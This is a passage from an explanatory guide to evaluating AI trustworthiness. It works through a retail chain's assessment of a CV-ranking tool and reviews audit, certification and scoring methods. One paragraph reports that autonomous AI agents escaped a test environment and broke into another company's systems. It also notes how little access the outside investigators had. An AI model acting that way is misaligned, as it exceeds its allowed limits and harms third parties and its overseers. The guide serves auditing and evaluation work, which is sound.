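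### When the vendor will not disclose

A vendor may refuse to answer even if it has nothing to hide. In their 2022 pilot, Fehr and colleagues found anecdotal evidence that companies were kept from answering by business constraints and by a lack of information about data from outside sources. The ranking tool's vendor has a contract to respect. But confidentiality is a much better reason for withholding the CVs than for withholding a table of test applicants by age band and type of job, because the table would identify nobody. The evaluator has four ways to proceed, and she can combine them.

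She can test the tool from outside, without access to the model or the vendor's data. Besides the trial on last year's applications, she could copy 200 applications, add a five-year employment gap to each copy, and compare the scores. If the copies score lower, the gap itself is lowering their scores. The comparison would not show why the tool penalises gaps, and the licence has to allow such testing. Many buyers skip this step. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a study in which only 44% of hospitals checked for bias locally, although they used models from the vendor of their patient records.

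The chain can ask for an independent report instead. A testing firm would sign a confidentiality agreement with the vendor, examine the test applicants and tell the chain only how they compare with the chain's own applicants. EU law uses a similar arrangement for medical AI. *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* (2026) explains that the private bodies that certify such systems may see the training, validation and test data where they need to. Vendors of recruitment software normally assess their own compliance, so the chain would have to negotiate for an independent report.

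Contract terms are best negotiated before signing. The chain has already signed, but it can still bargain because it has the right to return the tool within 90 days. It could require a summary of the test applicants with every update, notice before the scoring model changes, permission to run its own tests, and a refund if the vendor breaks these terms. For a new purchase, the list of users' questions in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026) is a good start because it pairs each question with the evidence a vendor should supply. For the question about training data, for example, the vendor should supply the sample size, gender distribution and ethnicity.

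If all this fails, the evaluator has to limit the conclusion. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (2025) proposes a label for medical software on which makers who don't know how race and ethnicity data were collected would say so, and state that they therefore cannot vouch for the data's quality. The chain's version could read: "The vendor did not disclose who its test applicants were, so we gave its bias report no weight as evidence about our own applicants."

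### The evidence for F1 to F5

Before the trial, the head of recruitment sets the limit for F3 at five percentage points for both selection rates and error rates. She explains in a note that a five-point gap in selection rates would keep about 200 applicants over 50 out of the top tens each year, and that recruiters could read that many extra applications.

The data analyst then has version 4.2 rank all 20,000 of last year's applications. He can work out age and employment gaps for 18,000 of them. The tool puts 612 of the 3,600 applicants over 50 (17%) in a top ten, and 2,988 of the 14,400 others (just under 21%). The rate is 16% for people with an employment gap and 20.5% for those without one. Both differences are within the limit.

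The error rates are less clear. Two recruiters read a random sample of 600 applications without seeing the scores and judge 180 applicants suitable. The tool left out 22 of the 36 suitable applicants over 50 (61%) and 78 of the 144 others (54%). The seven-point difference is above the limit, but with so few older applicants the margin of error is about 18 points either way. To cut the margin to five points, each recruiter would have to read about 7,800 applications, which would take 390 hours at three minutes per application. The chain decides to report the difference with its margin of error.

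| | Evidence | Main weakness | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: groups at risk | List of five groups with reasons; notes of talks with staff and applicants' representatives | The chain wrote the notes itself, so the evaluator asks two participants to confirm them | Met |
| F2: selection and error rates | The chain's trial for age and employment gaps; the vendor's report for sex | Error rates are imprecise for age and missing for other groups; the vendor's figures are for version 4.0; nobody measured disability or ethnic origin | Partly met |
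| F3: acceptable difference | Dated note by the head of recruitment | She had seen the vendor's rates, and no applicants had a say | Met |
| F4: resemblance of test applicants | The vendor's written refusal | Whether the vendor's test applicants resemble the chain's remains unknown | Not disclosed |
| F5: procedure above the limit | Written procedure; recruiters handled last year's applications without the tool | Nobody has tried the procedure, and recruiters may lack the time if the chain reduces their number after launch | Met |

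The refusal on F4 matters less than it would have two weeks earlier, because the chain now has rates from its own applicants for age and employment gaps. It matters most for sex, where the only figures come from an older version and from people the vendor will not describe. The analyst can estimate rates by sex if the chain's application forms record a title such as Mr or Ms.

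## Choosing evaluators and handling disagreement

So far, one evaluator has judged most of the answers about the ranking tool. She is careful, but she isn't a lawyer or a statistician, and she has never had to fill six warehouse posts in a week. Another evaluator with the same evidence might answer some questions differently, and the chain needs to know which ones and why.

### Who can answer which questions

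| Kind of question | Expertise needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates, test design, security | Statistics, machine learning, IT security | The chain's data analyst; the vendor's engineers |
| Duties towards applicants and staff | Employment, equality and data protection law | The chain's employment lawyer |
| Whether the top ten are suitable | Knowledge of the jobs | Recruiters, warehouse and shop managers |
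| Whether recruiters rely on the scores too much | Human behaviour and screen design | An outside usability researcher |
| Effects on applicants | Experience of applying and being rejected | Applicants, or a charity that helps jobseekers |
| How large a difference between groups is acceptable | Ethics, and the authority to decide | The whole team advises; the head of recruitment decides |

The vendor's engineers know the most about the model, but they also want the chain to keep it, so they should supply answers without judging whether those answers are good enough. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar rule from five assessments with Z-Inspection, a process in which an interdisciplinary team examines an AI system together with the organisation responsible for it. When that organisation had bought the system, the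 assessors kept the vendor off the team. In some cases, the customer also passed on all the team's questions so that the team and the vendor had no direct contact.

Vetter and colleagues found teams of 10 to 20 people most efficient. Their example team has 15 members: a leader, a note-taker, two people from the organisation responsible for the system, three experts in the field where it is used, three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers and one representative of the users. Nobody on the team represents the people the system affects, although the paper lists that role as required. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their past teams lacked experts on human behaviour and screen design. The chain should fill both gaps, since its main worries are applications that nobody reads and recruiters who trust the ranking too much.

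Fifteen people would be too many for one ranking tool, so the chain settles on five: the evaluator, the data analyst, the employment lawyer, an experienced recruiter and an adviser from a charity for older jobseekers. A usability researcher joins for one day to watch the rehearsal. If nobody on the team can answer a question, the High-Level Expert Group on AI advises seeking outside help, which is better than relying on a guess.

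### Self-assessment and external assessment

Self-assessment is cheap and gives evaluators easy access to information. An evaluator who wants to know how a recruiter reads the scores can ask in person. The organisation also learns from the work. For example, the chain noticed that it had no limit on differences between groups only because it had to answer F3.

But insiders have an interest in the result. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns that staff may lose their independence if they audit controls they recently helped design. The head of recruitment set the limit in F3 and would run the procedure in F5, so she shouldn't judge whether either is adequate. The paper also describes mixed arrangements, such as Anthropic pairing its internal analysis of sabotage risks with a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

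External assessors have less reason to be lenient, unless they depend on the company they assess. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, objects that companies still either evaluate their own systems or select the outside assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction.

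Outside evaluators, however, often see less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Under such restrictions, even honest investigators may miss the most important facts.

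How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits while varying how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a model the auditor could use to analyse the responses. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, more queries and a larger analysis model helped more than access to the internals. For detecting whether a developer had substituted false responses for the model's real ones, access to the internals was decisive.

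The fairness simulation used small models with only five inputs, trained on artificial data, so it is a rough guide at best to a program that reads CVs. But the results suggest that an outsider could test the ranking tool for age bias fairly well with thousands of applications and no access to its internals. The outsider should run the tool independently, because the vendor could supply false results.

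### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that companies "cannot earn trust through self-attestation", however useful their internal testing is. They reason that buyers can't tell a carefully tested system from one with equally good marketing, so buyers discount every company's claims and the careful company gets little reward for its testing. Publishing more information doesn't necessarily help, because competitors and plaintiffs can use a documented weakness against the company, a risk it could avoid by keeping quiet.

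They compared ten instruments for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They propose a certificate that an independent body would award. It would:

- give results that buyers can compare;
- cover the system in use, not just the model;
- measure benefits as well as risks;
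- come from a body with no conflict of interest with the AI industry;
- be simple enough to influence purchasing decisions.

Industry could capture the certifiers too. Proposed remedies include public-interest governance, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, and regular checks of whether different certifiers reach consistent results.

The diagnosis is more convincing than the proposed remedy, certification. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification would not demand too much new measurement, because leading AI companies already produce most of the evidence. That may be true of those companies, but the ranking tool's vendor won't describe its test applicants. The evidence that certification works comes from other fields, such as green buildings and data security, where certifiers have an easier job. Measuring a building's energy use is simpler than establishing whether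 a ranking tool finds better shelf-stackers.

New York City is a closer comparison. Employers there may use automated hiring tools only after an independent bias audit, and must publish a summary of the results (Hogan Lovells, *United States of America*). In December 2025, a state audit found the city's enforcement "ineffective". Its criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). A rule requiring independent assessors achieves little unless someone checks that employers follow it.

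Lawmakers are nevertheless moving towards independent evaluation of AI. Connecticut approved a pilot programme for independent verification organisations in June 2026. In September, California's governor signed laws creating a framework for such organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

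Research on audits has the same gap between aim and practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents reviewed didn't specify the auditor's role. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence about the literature than about working auditors.

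A certificate would help the retail chain with questions about the vendor's training data and security, which the chain can't examine itself. It wouldn't show how twenty particular recruiters use the ranking. The chain therefore keeps its self-assessment and hires an outside statistician for two days to rerun the fairness trial.

### Four assessments of one product recommender

In a study for a workshop held in August 2026, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud compared four assessments of the same product, all made with the same questionnaire. The product is an off-the-shelf recommender that a Norwegian trading platform bought to suggest second-hand goods, based on data such as users' browsing, earlier purchases and demographics. The researchers mapped a buyer's path from search to delivery and limited the assessment to the point where the recommender is used.

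The three researchers, with expertise in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, acted as analysts. They first studied ALTAI together. To calibrate, each independently completed the section on human agency and oversight, noted anything ambiguous or impossible to answer, and discussed these notes with the others. They did not calibrate on the other six requirements. Each then completed the whole list separately. A senior manager and a senior technical employee at the platform completed a fourth assessment together.

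| Assessment | Transparency | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0 | Fairness 0; privacy moderate; the rest low to middling |
| Analyst 2 | About 3 | Most requirements about 3; robustness about 1.5 |
| Analyst 3 | About 3 | Societal and environmental well-being 3.5 to 4; accountability about 3; fairness below 1 |
| Platform's staff | About 4 | Privacy about 4; the other five about 1 to 1.5 |

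A customer who saw only the staff's diagram would think transparency was one of the product's strengths, while one who saw only Analyst 1's would think the product was not transparent at all. The only partial agreement was on technical robustness and safety, which scored low across the assessments. But the analysts all lacked security test results and performance evaluations, so their low scores may reflect those missing documents more than the product itself.

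The platform's staff scored their own system lower on accountability than Analysts 2 and 3 did, so they did not favor it on every measure. Their high score for transparency is harder to explain because, like the analysts, they couldn't answer several questions about the recommender's internals. They may have been thinking of what the platform tells its customers, which they knew better than the analysts did.

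ALTAI's web tool has no "don't know" option, so the analysts had to guess, which makes the numbers especially hard to compare. Two analysts who know equally little may give different answers, one choosing 0 because there is no evidence of a safeguard and the other choosing 3 because a commercial product probably has one. The retail chain's "unknown" answer would have let both record that they didn't know.

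Tokas and colleagues identify two sources of variation. Assessors had different access to information, which better documents and a clearer scope can improve. They also made different value judgements, for example about what counts as fair, and these differences can persist even when everyone has complete information. The researchers say their single case can't separate the effects of these two sources from each other or from ambiguity in ALTAI's questions. They deliberately didn't seek the vendor's confidential documents, because they wanted to reproduce the conditions that buyers face. A follow-up study could give every assessor the same complete file and see how much disagreement remains.

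When the researchers asked how useful the analysis had been for evaluating the recommender's quality and functionality, the platform's staff replied "Very little useful". They thought the questions suited companies that develop their own algorithms. They called the method very thorough, and the researchers found that it helped people discuss the system and notice concerns, but the platform mainly got broad recommendations, such as informing users quickly about new threats. ALTAI also recommended a "stop button", which makes little sense for a system that suggests sofas.

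### Three psychiatrists and one scoring guide

Evaluators can disagree even if they share a profession and see the same material. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The messages ranged from mild to severe and from indirect to explicit, and covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. The responses came from four models that are now old, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

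In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists reviewed the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. Each then rated every response alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it. The scales included empathy, correctness, likelihood of harm, and boundaries (how clearly the AI stated its limits). Agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, on a measure where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm produced some of the largest differences, and responses about attention disorders the smallest.

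When scoring boundaries, one psychiatrist, called C in the study, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a high score required the AI to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. Their scores differed because they disagreed about what an AI should say to a person in distress, not because either had misread the responses.

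Jafari and colleagues trace the psychiatrists' disagreement to different professional principles. Psychiatrist A put avoiding direct harm first. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold response counted as a failure. C stressed cultural context and how little an AI knows about the user. If A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the average is a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

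They conclude that more calibration or discussion couldn't resolve such differences and might only push the experts to conform, which is probably too pessimistic. The boundaries scale combined a question of fact, whether the response said it came from an AI, with a question of principle, whether it should have. Raters would rarely disagree about the first if they were asked it separately, and the second needs to be answered only once instead of 360 times. Missing information may explain some of the other disagreement, since B pointed out that each rater had to imagine who would receive the response.

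The finding about principles is also based on ratings from three people, who explained their reasoning only after finishing. The paper's descriptions of its harm scales also conflict. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results, a high score means more harm. C's averages on the two harm scales were above 4.7, so C found the responses either almost harmless or extremely dangerous, depending on which description is correct. This makes it hard to accept the claim that C's ratings were consistently strict, although it doesn't affect the result on boundaries.

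### How Z-Inspection reaches a shared view

Z-Inspection takes disagreement between experts as its starting point. It has three phases, which its developers call set-up, assess and resolve.

During set-up, the team establishes who requested the assessment, what will happen to the results, and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. It agrees on how to handle confidential information, recruits the experts, and decides which parts of the system and its surroundings to examine. One member keeps a log throughout.

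The assessment begins with scenarios that describe who will use the system, for what, in which setting and with what expectations. The organisation responsible for the system presents it in workshops and answers questions. Vetter and colleagues noticed that such organisations tended to control the account of how people would use their system. The assessment team therefore records the organisation's information separately from its own and presses for claims it can verify. For example, the organisation would have to replace "The tool saves recruiters time" with a claim such as "Recruiters fill a post in nine days instead of twelve" and provide records to support it.

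The experts then split into groups by background, such as medicine, technology and law. Each group studies the scenarios separately, so that it can form a view before hearing the others, and writes a preliminary report in its own words. The groups exchange comments on these reports before finishing them.

Next, each group maps its issues to the seven European requirements. In an assessment of a system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients, the experts found that it was hard to see how an image led to a score. They mapped this issue to transparency, human agency and oversight, and technical robustness and safety. Vetter and colleagues found that mapping issues to the seven requirements worked best. They also tried the expert group's four ethical principles, which were too coarse, and its detailed sub-requirements, which gave people too many options.

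People from all the groups then merge the lists and agree on a final version. This was difficult in the COVID-19 case, where over 40 experts had found more than 50 issues. Different groups had described similar problems in different words and assigned them to very different requirements. The team used software to cluster descriptions with similar meanings, and people then discussed the clusters and decided by consensus.

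Consensus here means that the evaluators agree on the list of issues, though not necessarily on every question behind them. If two experts have good evidence for opposite views, the team records both views. One such dispute concerned a tool that helps dermatologists recognise malignant skin lesions, and it led the developers to reconsider the tool's main goal.

In the resolve phase, the team's recommendations depend on the kind of conflict it found. In a true dilemma, the organisation has to give up part of one value for another, and should say openly what it chose and why. A practical dilemma might disappear with more data or testing. In a false dilemma, the team has found an option that satisfies both values, and recommends it. For example, recruiters might think they have to choose between speed and fairness to applicants with unusual CVs, until someone suggests reading only those CVs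 by hand.

The process has weaknesses that a retail chain would also face. The experts are unpaid volunteers, so contributions are uneven, and past teams had nobody available to review code or test the system's security by attacking it. The organisation can withhold information or ignore the recommendations. The assessments fall between self-assessment and independent third-party assessment, because outsiders do much of the work but depend on the organisation's cooperation. Vetter and colleagues use both terms for them in different places.

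*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) applied the process to a Korean tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes, and added a human rights assessment. Three groups worked in parallel on ethics and law, medicine, and technology. The medical group met with the developers at first, then worked without them. It found that explanations about individual genes can be correct but useless to a doctor with a patient waiting. Five of the 16 authors work at the university school that built the tool. This overlap is reasonable when the aim is to improve a design, but it would be a problem if a hospital wanted independent approval.

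### A procedure for the ranking tool

The chain borrows the separate first round from Z-Inspection and adds a stricter way of sorting the disagreements. It has five steps.

**1. Calibrate.** The team practises on the chain's shift-planning software, using one question from each of the seven requirements. Members compare how they understood the questions and what they thought "met" required. The evaluator then rewrites any definition that two people read differently. The aim is for members to agree on what the words mean, not on how strict to be.

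**2. Separate answers.** Two members with relevant knowledge answer each of the 41 questions due before launch. They use the same evidence, may answer "unknown", and write a rationale without seeing each other's answers. Borg and colleagues instead passed one draft from group to group. That takes less time, but a reviewer who starts from a finished answer may never think of a different one.

**3. Compare reasons.** The pairs agree on 29 questions and differ on 12. The evaluator reads the rationales for all 41, because evaluators can disagree even when their answers match. For example, both members of a pair answered "partly met" on recruiters' training, but one was concerned about the six absent recruiters and the other about the missing instructions on overruling, so the chain has to fix both problems.

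**4. Correct factual errors.** In five of the 12 cases, one person had missed a piece of evidence. For example, the lawyer had answered that automatic rejections were on because the manual describes this as the standard setting, but changed her answer when she saw the screenshot of the chain's own settings. In four other cases, the two had still understood a term differently, so the evaluator clarifies the term and they answer again. Members may change an answer only by pointing to evidence or a definition, and the original stays on file. This makes it harder for a senior colleague to get their way by insisting.

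**5. Recording the remaining disagreements**
Three disagreements are about values. The most important is over the limit of five percentage points on differences between groups, which the lawyer accepts. The charity's adviser thinks the limit should be two points, because many older applicants have already been rejected elsewhere for their age. The evaluator had him write this down before she showed him the trial results, so he couldn't choose a limit to fit them.

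In the chain's trial, the selection rates for applicants over 50 and for the others differed by 3.75 points, so the tool passes under the lawyer's limit but fails under the adviser's. The evaluator records both limits, the reasons for each and the result under each. The head of recruitment then has to choose one and sign her name to the choice. The evaluator doesn't average the two limits because that would give 3.5 points, which nobody had argued for and which the tool would narrowly fail.

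## Forming and justifying the overall opinion

The chain's team has answered the 41 questions due before launch and recorded three disagreements it could not settle. The head of recruitment needs one conclusion, and the quickest way to get one is to turn the answers into numbers and combine them.

The first round of answers on fairness is enough to test this. The chain had a list of groups at risk (F1, scored 1), incomplete figures for selection and error rates (F2, 0.5), no limit on differences between groups (F3, 0), no information on the vendor's test applicants (F4, unknown) and a procedure for differences above the limit (F5, 1).

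### One set of answers, several scores

Suppose the chain had decided to launch the tool as planned at 0.7 or above, use it under conditions from 0.6 up to 0.7, and return it below 0.6.

| Method | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, unknown counts as 0 | 2.5 ÷ 5 | 0.5 | Return the tool |
| Mean, unknown left out | 2.5 ÷ 4 | 0.625 | Use it under conditions |
| Mean, unknown counts as 1 | 3.5 ÷ 5 | 0.7 | Launch as planned |
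| Lowest known answer | 0 | 0 | Return the tool |

The three means lead to three different decisions only because the evaluator treated one unanswered question differently in each. Leaving F4 out has the same effect as giving it a score of 0.625, so it isn't a neutral choice. An evaluator who has to report a mean should at least report the range, from 0.5 to 0.7.

Taking a mean also assumes that a good answer can make up for a bad one. Here the chain gets two full points for a list and a procedure, neither of which helps an older applicant if the ranking is biased. The mean can also rise without any change in how the tool ranks applicants. When the head of recruitment wrote down her limit for F3, the mean of the four known answers rose from 0.625 to 0.875.

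A weighted mean lets the evaluator give more important questions more influence, but she has to justify the weights. If F1 and F5 count double, because lists and procedures are what the chain can control before launch, the four known answers average 0.75 and the chain launches the tool. If F2 and F3 count double, because a list and a procedure are of little use without them, the average is 0.5 and the chain sends the tool back. Both reasons sound sensible, so an evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the answers can get almost any decision she wants.

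Using the lowest answer as the overall opinion prevents good record-keeping from making up for discrimination, but it treats all zeros as equally serious. The 0 for F3 meant that a manager had not yet written a note, which took her an afternoon to write. The overall opinion would have been the same if the 0 had meant that the tool never placed older applicants in a top ten. With 41 questions, most systems will have at least one 0.

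### Decisive conditions

A compromise is to specify in advance a few findings that decide the overall opinion regardless of the other answers. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) adds such conditions to a weighted average. It scores AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools, from 0 to 100 on ten aspects. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total at 30 if the agent scores 29.9 or less on security, reporting its tools' results faithfully, or keeping to the expected course of action.

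Because of the cap, a small difference in one score can change the total sharply. If the same agent scored 30 for security instead of 29.9, its total would be 94.4 instead of 30. There is no cap for whether the agent still follows the user's instruction after an attacker has tried to replace it. An agent could score 0 on that and still total 85, although in practice its security score would probably fall too. Nag and colleagues have not yet calibrated the weights against evidence.

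In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a pass/fail rule instead of a weighted total. They tested a language model on questions about renting a home in New South Wales, and judged whether each response got the law right, whether its evidence supported it, and whether the model should have answered at all. They also listed seven kinds of "hard failure", such as an invented citation or law from the wrong jurisdiction. A response counts as trustworthy only if it passes every test that applies and has no hard failure. They calculate this by multiplying ones and zeros, so a single 0 makes the result 0.

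Two of the five set-ups had the same accuracy on the 300 test questions, 83.7%, but one had hard failures in 35 responses (11.7%) and the other in 24 (8.0%). The underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old, so these rates are no guide to current models. The comparison still illustrates that two systems with equal accuracy can differ in how often they make the errors that would hurt a tenant most.

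Decisive conditions work only for failures someone anticipated. People can also disagree about where to set them, as the chain's team did over the limit that triggers the procedure in F5.

### What ALTAI's scores leave out

ALTAI's web tool shows a separate score for each requirement instead of a single total. But in their 2023 review, Radclyffe and colleagues found faults in these scores besides the unclear weighting of questions.

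The scores don't reflect how risky a system is. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that software that helps to fly a plane needs much stricter governance than software that allocates its seats. And although the tool recommends first assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights, failing or skipping that assessment has little or no effect on the result. A system that violates people's rights could therefore have an excellent diagram. The reviewers call this an urgent oversight, and it is their most serious criticism.

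Their other main complaint is that organisations can't compare themselves with their peers, as they can with credit ratings or car safety ratings. They would also expect less of a start-up than of a multinational, and less of a company that is only experimenting with AI. Comparisons could help a manager decide how urgently to improve. But they are a poor basis for approving a system, since a biased tool does the same harm to the applicants it rejects even if other retailers' tools are worse.

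Radclyffe and colleagues also credit ALTAI with moving the discussion from broad principles to the procedures that organisations have in place. They praise its wide scope, which covers law, ethics and robustness, and its recommendations, which give even inexperienced organisations somewhere to start.

They also praise it for showing that a governance review can produce an objective numerical result. A score is objective only if different assessors would arrive at roughly the same one, so this claim is harder to accept now that Tokas and colleagues have reported transparency scores from 0 to about 4 for the same product recommender.

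### Can a formula replace judgement?

Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, propose a more careful way of calculating an overall score. They worked in Confiance.ai, a French research programme, and borrowed from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several conflicting criteria. Their approach has four steps:

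1. arrange the properties that matter in a tree, from general to specific;
2. measure each specific property;
3. convert every measurement to a common scale, from 0 (entirely absent) to 1 (fully satisfied);
4. combine the results into higher-level scores.

The third step already depends on people's values, because someone has to decide how to convert the ranking tool's age difference of 3.75 points to a scale from 0 to 1. If a difference of five points counts as 0, the tool scores 0.25. If a difference of ten points counts as 0, it scores 0.625. Mattioli and colleagues accept that values affect the scores and recommend building the scales from stakeholders' preferences.

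For the fourth step, they point out that a weighted sum works only if the criteria are independent of each other. The chain's limit (F3) and its procedure for when the limit is exceeded (F5) clearly aren't independent, because nothing can trigger the procedure without a limit. They suggest the Choquet integral, a formula that assigns a value to each combination of criteria as well as to each criterion alone.

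With two criteria, the evaluator multiplies the lower score by the value of having both. She then adds the difference between the scores, multiplied by the value of the higher-scoring criterion alone. Suppose having both a limit and a procedure is worth 1, but a procedure alone is worth 0.1. In the first round, the limit scored 0 and the procedure 1, so the result is 0 × 1 + (1 − 0) × 0.1 = 0.1. A simple mean would give 0.5, which is much too high for a procedure without a limit.

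But somebody had to choose the 0.1, and the full formula needs a value for every combination except none and all. That is 30 values for five questions and 126 for seven requirements, though simplified versions need fewer. Mattioli and colleagues described their aggregation step as work in progress.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) shows how much the weights matter. It uses published test results for eight language models, all now old. GPT-4 came first when robustness had most of the weight, while Llama 2 came first when the weights were equal or favoured avoiding toxic language. Models can also be compared without weights by discarding only those that another model matches or beats on everything, but in Steinle's experiments this never eliminated more than 48% of the candidates.

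Steinle draws many sets of weights at random around the user's stated preferences and recommends the model that wins most often. This is a good way to test whether a choice depends on the exact weights. But the user still has to supply the preferences and how firmly they hold them. The method also only finds the best of several candidates, while the retail chain has one tool and needs to know whether it is good enough.

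*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to reduce subjectivity. It represents an AI system as a network that links the system's components to aspects of ALTAI's requirements, such as traceability, and scores the network with two algorithms designed for ranking web pages. PageRank gives a high score to anything that many important items link to. TrustRank starts from a few "seeds" that people have declared trustworthy and passes trust from them along the links.

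In their invented example for transparency, traceability scored 0.4805 when the seeds were the three aspects of transparency and 0.1116 when they were three of the system's components, with no change to the system and no testing in between. Traceability ranked above explainability in the first case and below it in the second.

A more basic problem is that the scores in each network add up to 1, so they are shares of trust rather than measurements of how trustworthy anything is. Two systems with the same links and seeds would get the same scores even if one worked well and the other didn't. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of seeds is subjective, that they lacked data on real systems, and that links alone can't capture trustworthiness. They still call their method less subjective than self-assessment, but their examples don't support this.

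The method could help assessors decide which components to examine. If a component has a high PageRank score and a low TrustRank score, much of the system depends on it, but it has little connection to anything trusted. In the ranking tool, such a component might be the program that extracts jobs and qualifications from CVs.

All of these formulas move subjective choices into the weights, scales or seeds. That has some value, because colleagues can dispute a weight that is written down, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But a reader who sees a score of 0.4805 may mistake the four decimal places for precision.

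### PROBAST+AI and structured judgement

The most developed alternative, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), is a tool for appraising healthcare models that estimate a person's probability of having or developing a condition. It has 16 "signalling questions" on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Reviewers judge development and evaluation separately because a careful evaluation can reliably show that a badly built model performs poorly, while a careless one can make a well-built model look better or worse than it is.

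Both sets of questions cover the same four domains, which also suit the ranking tool fairly well:

| Domain | Questions on development | Questions on evaluation | Equivalent for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | 3 | 3 | Do last year's applicants resemble this year's? |
| Predictors (the information the model uses) | 4 | 4 | Does the tool read every CV layout equally well? |
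| Outcome (what the model predicts) | 4 | 4 | How did the recruiters decide who was suitable? |
| Analysis | 5 | 7 | Did the sample contain enough older applicants? |

Reviewers first define the purpose of their assessment and classify the type of study. They then answer each signalling question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" or, where appropriate, "not applicable". They use these answers to judge whether the concern about each domain is low, high or unclear, and write down their reasons. Finally, they combine the four domain judgements into an overall judgement.

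A "no" signals a possible problem, but reviewers can still decide not to rate the domain high. They need this freedom for the evaluation question of whether the people who assessed the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. For the chain's trial, the answer is no, because the two recruiters judged suitability by reading the same applications that the tool had ranked. They hadn't seen the tool's scores, so they couldn't copy them. But if the recruiters and the tool both undervalue people who have taken a career break, their agreement would count as success in the trial.

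The concern is high if the chain is meant to show that the tool finds people who will do the job well, but a low rating is defensible if it is meant to show only that the tool finds applications a careful recruiter would also pick. The chain should support the more modest claim.

A high risk of bias in one domain can decide the overall judgement because all four domains affect the same result. If the recruiters had misjudged who was suitable, reading 6,000 applications instead of 600 would have made the chain's result more precise without correcting the error. The guidance for the original 2019 PROBAST therefore rates the overall risk of bias as low only if all four domains are rated low, and one domain rated high normally makes the overall rating high. This is stricter than an average but more sensible than taking the lowest of 41 answers, because reviewers have already judged whether the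 problems in each domain are serious.

The rule produced very different results in two recent reviews. *Prediction models for sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* (2026) rated five of 15 studies high overall, each because of a single domain, which was outcome in four studies and analysis in one. Nine other studies were low and one was unclear, so the overall ratings help a reader choose among them. In *Risk prediction models for oral frailty in older adults* (2026), all 17 studies were high overall, seven of them because of the analysis alone. All 17 ratings may well be correct, but a reader who wants the least bad model has to compare the ratings for the separate domains.

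Moons and colleagues allow an exception when reviewers rated the analysis high because nobody tested the model on data from outside the original study. Reviewers may still rate the study low overall if its developers used a large dataset and some form of internal testing, and the other three domains were low. Some reviewers prefer a mechanical rule. *Early Predictive Accuracy of Machine Learning for Hemorrhagic Transformation* (2025), a review of models that predict bleeding after a stroke, rated a domain high for a single "no" or "probably no", and a study high for a single high domain. One answer out of 20 could therefore decide the overall rating. This rule makes reviewers more consistent, but it removes the judgement the tool was designed for.

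PROBAST+AI also assesses a study's quality separately from its applicability, meaning whether its participants, predictors and outcome match the reader's intended use. A trial of the ranking tool on a bank's applicants could have a low risk of bias and still raise high concern about applicability to the chain. *QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026), which presents a related tool for studies of diagnostic tests, now includes a formal overall judgement and space for the rationale behind judgements. Reviewers also assess each estimate of accuracy instead of the study as a whole. The chain should also assess each estimate separately, since its trial produced fairly precise selection rates but very imprecise error rates.

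### The ranking tool's requirement profile

The evaluator adopts the three ratings from PROBAST+AI and applies them to ALTAI's seven requirements:

| Requirement | Concern | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
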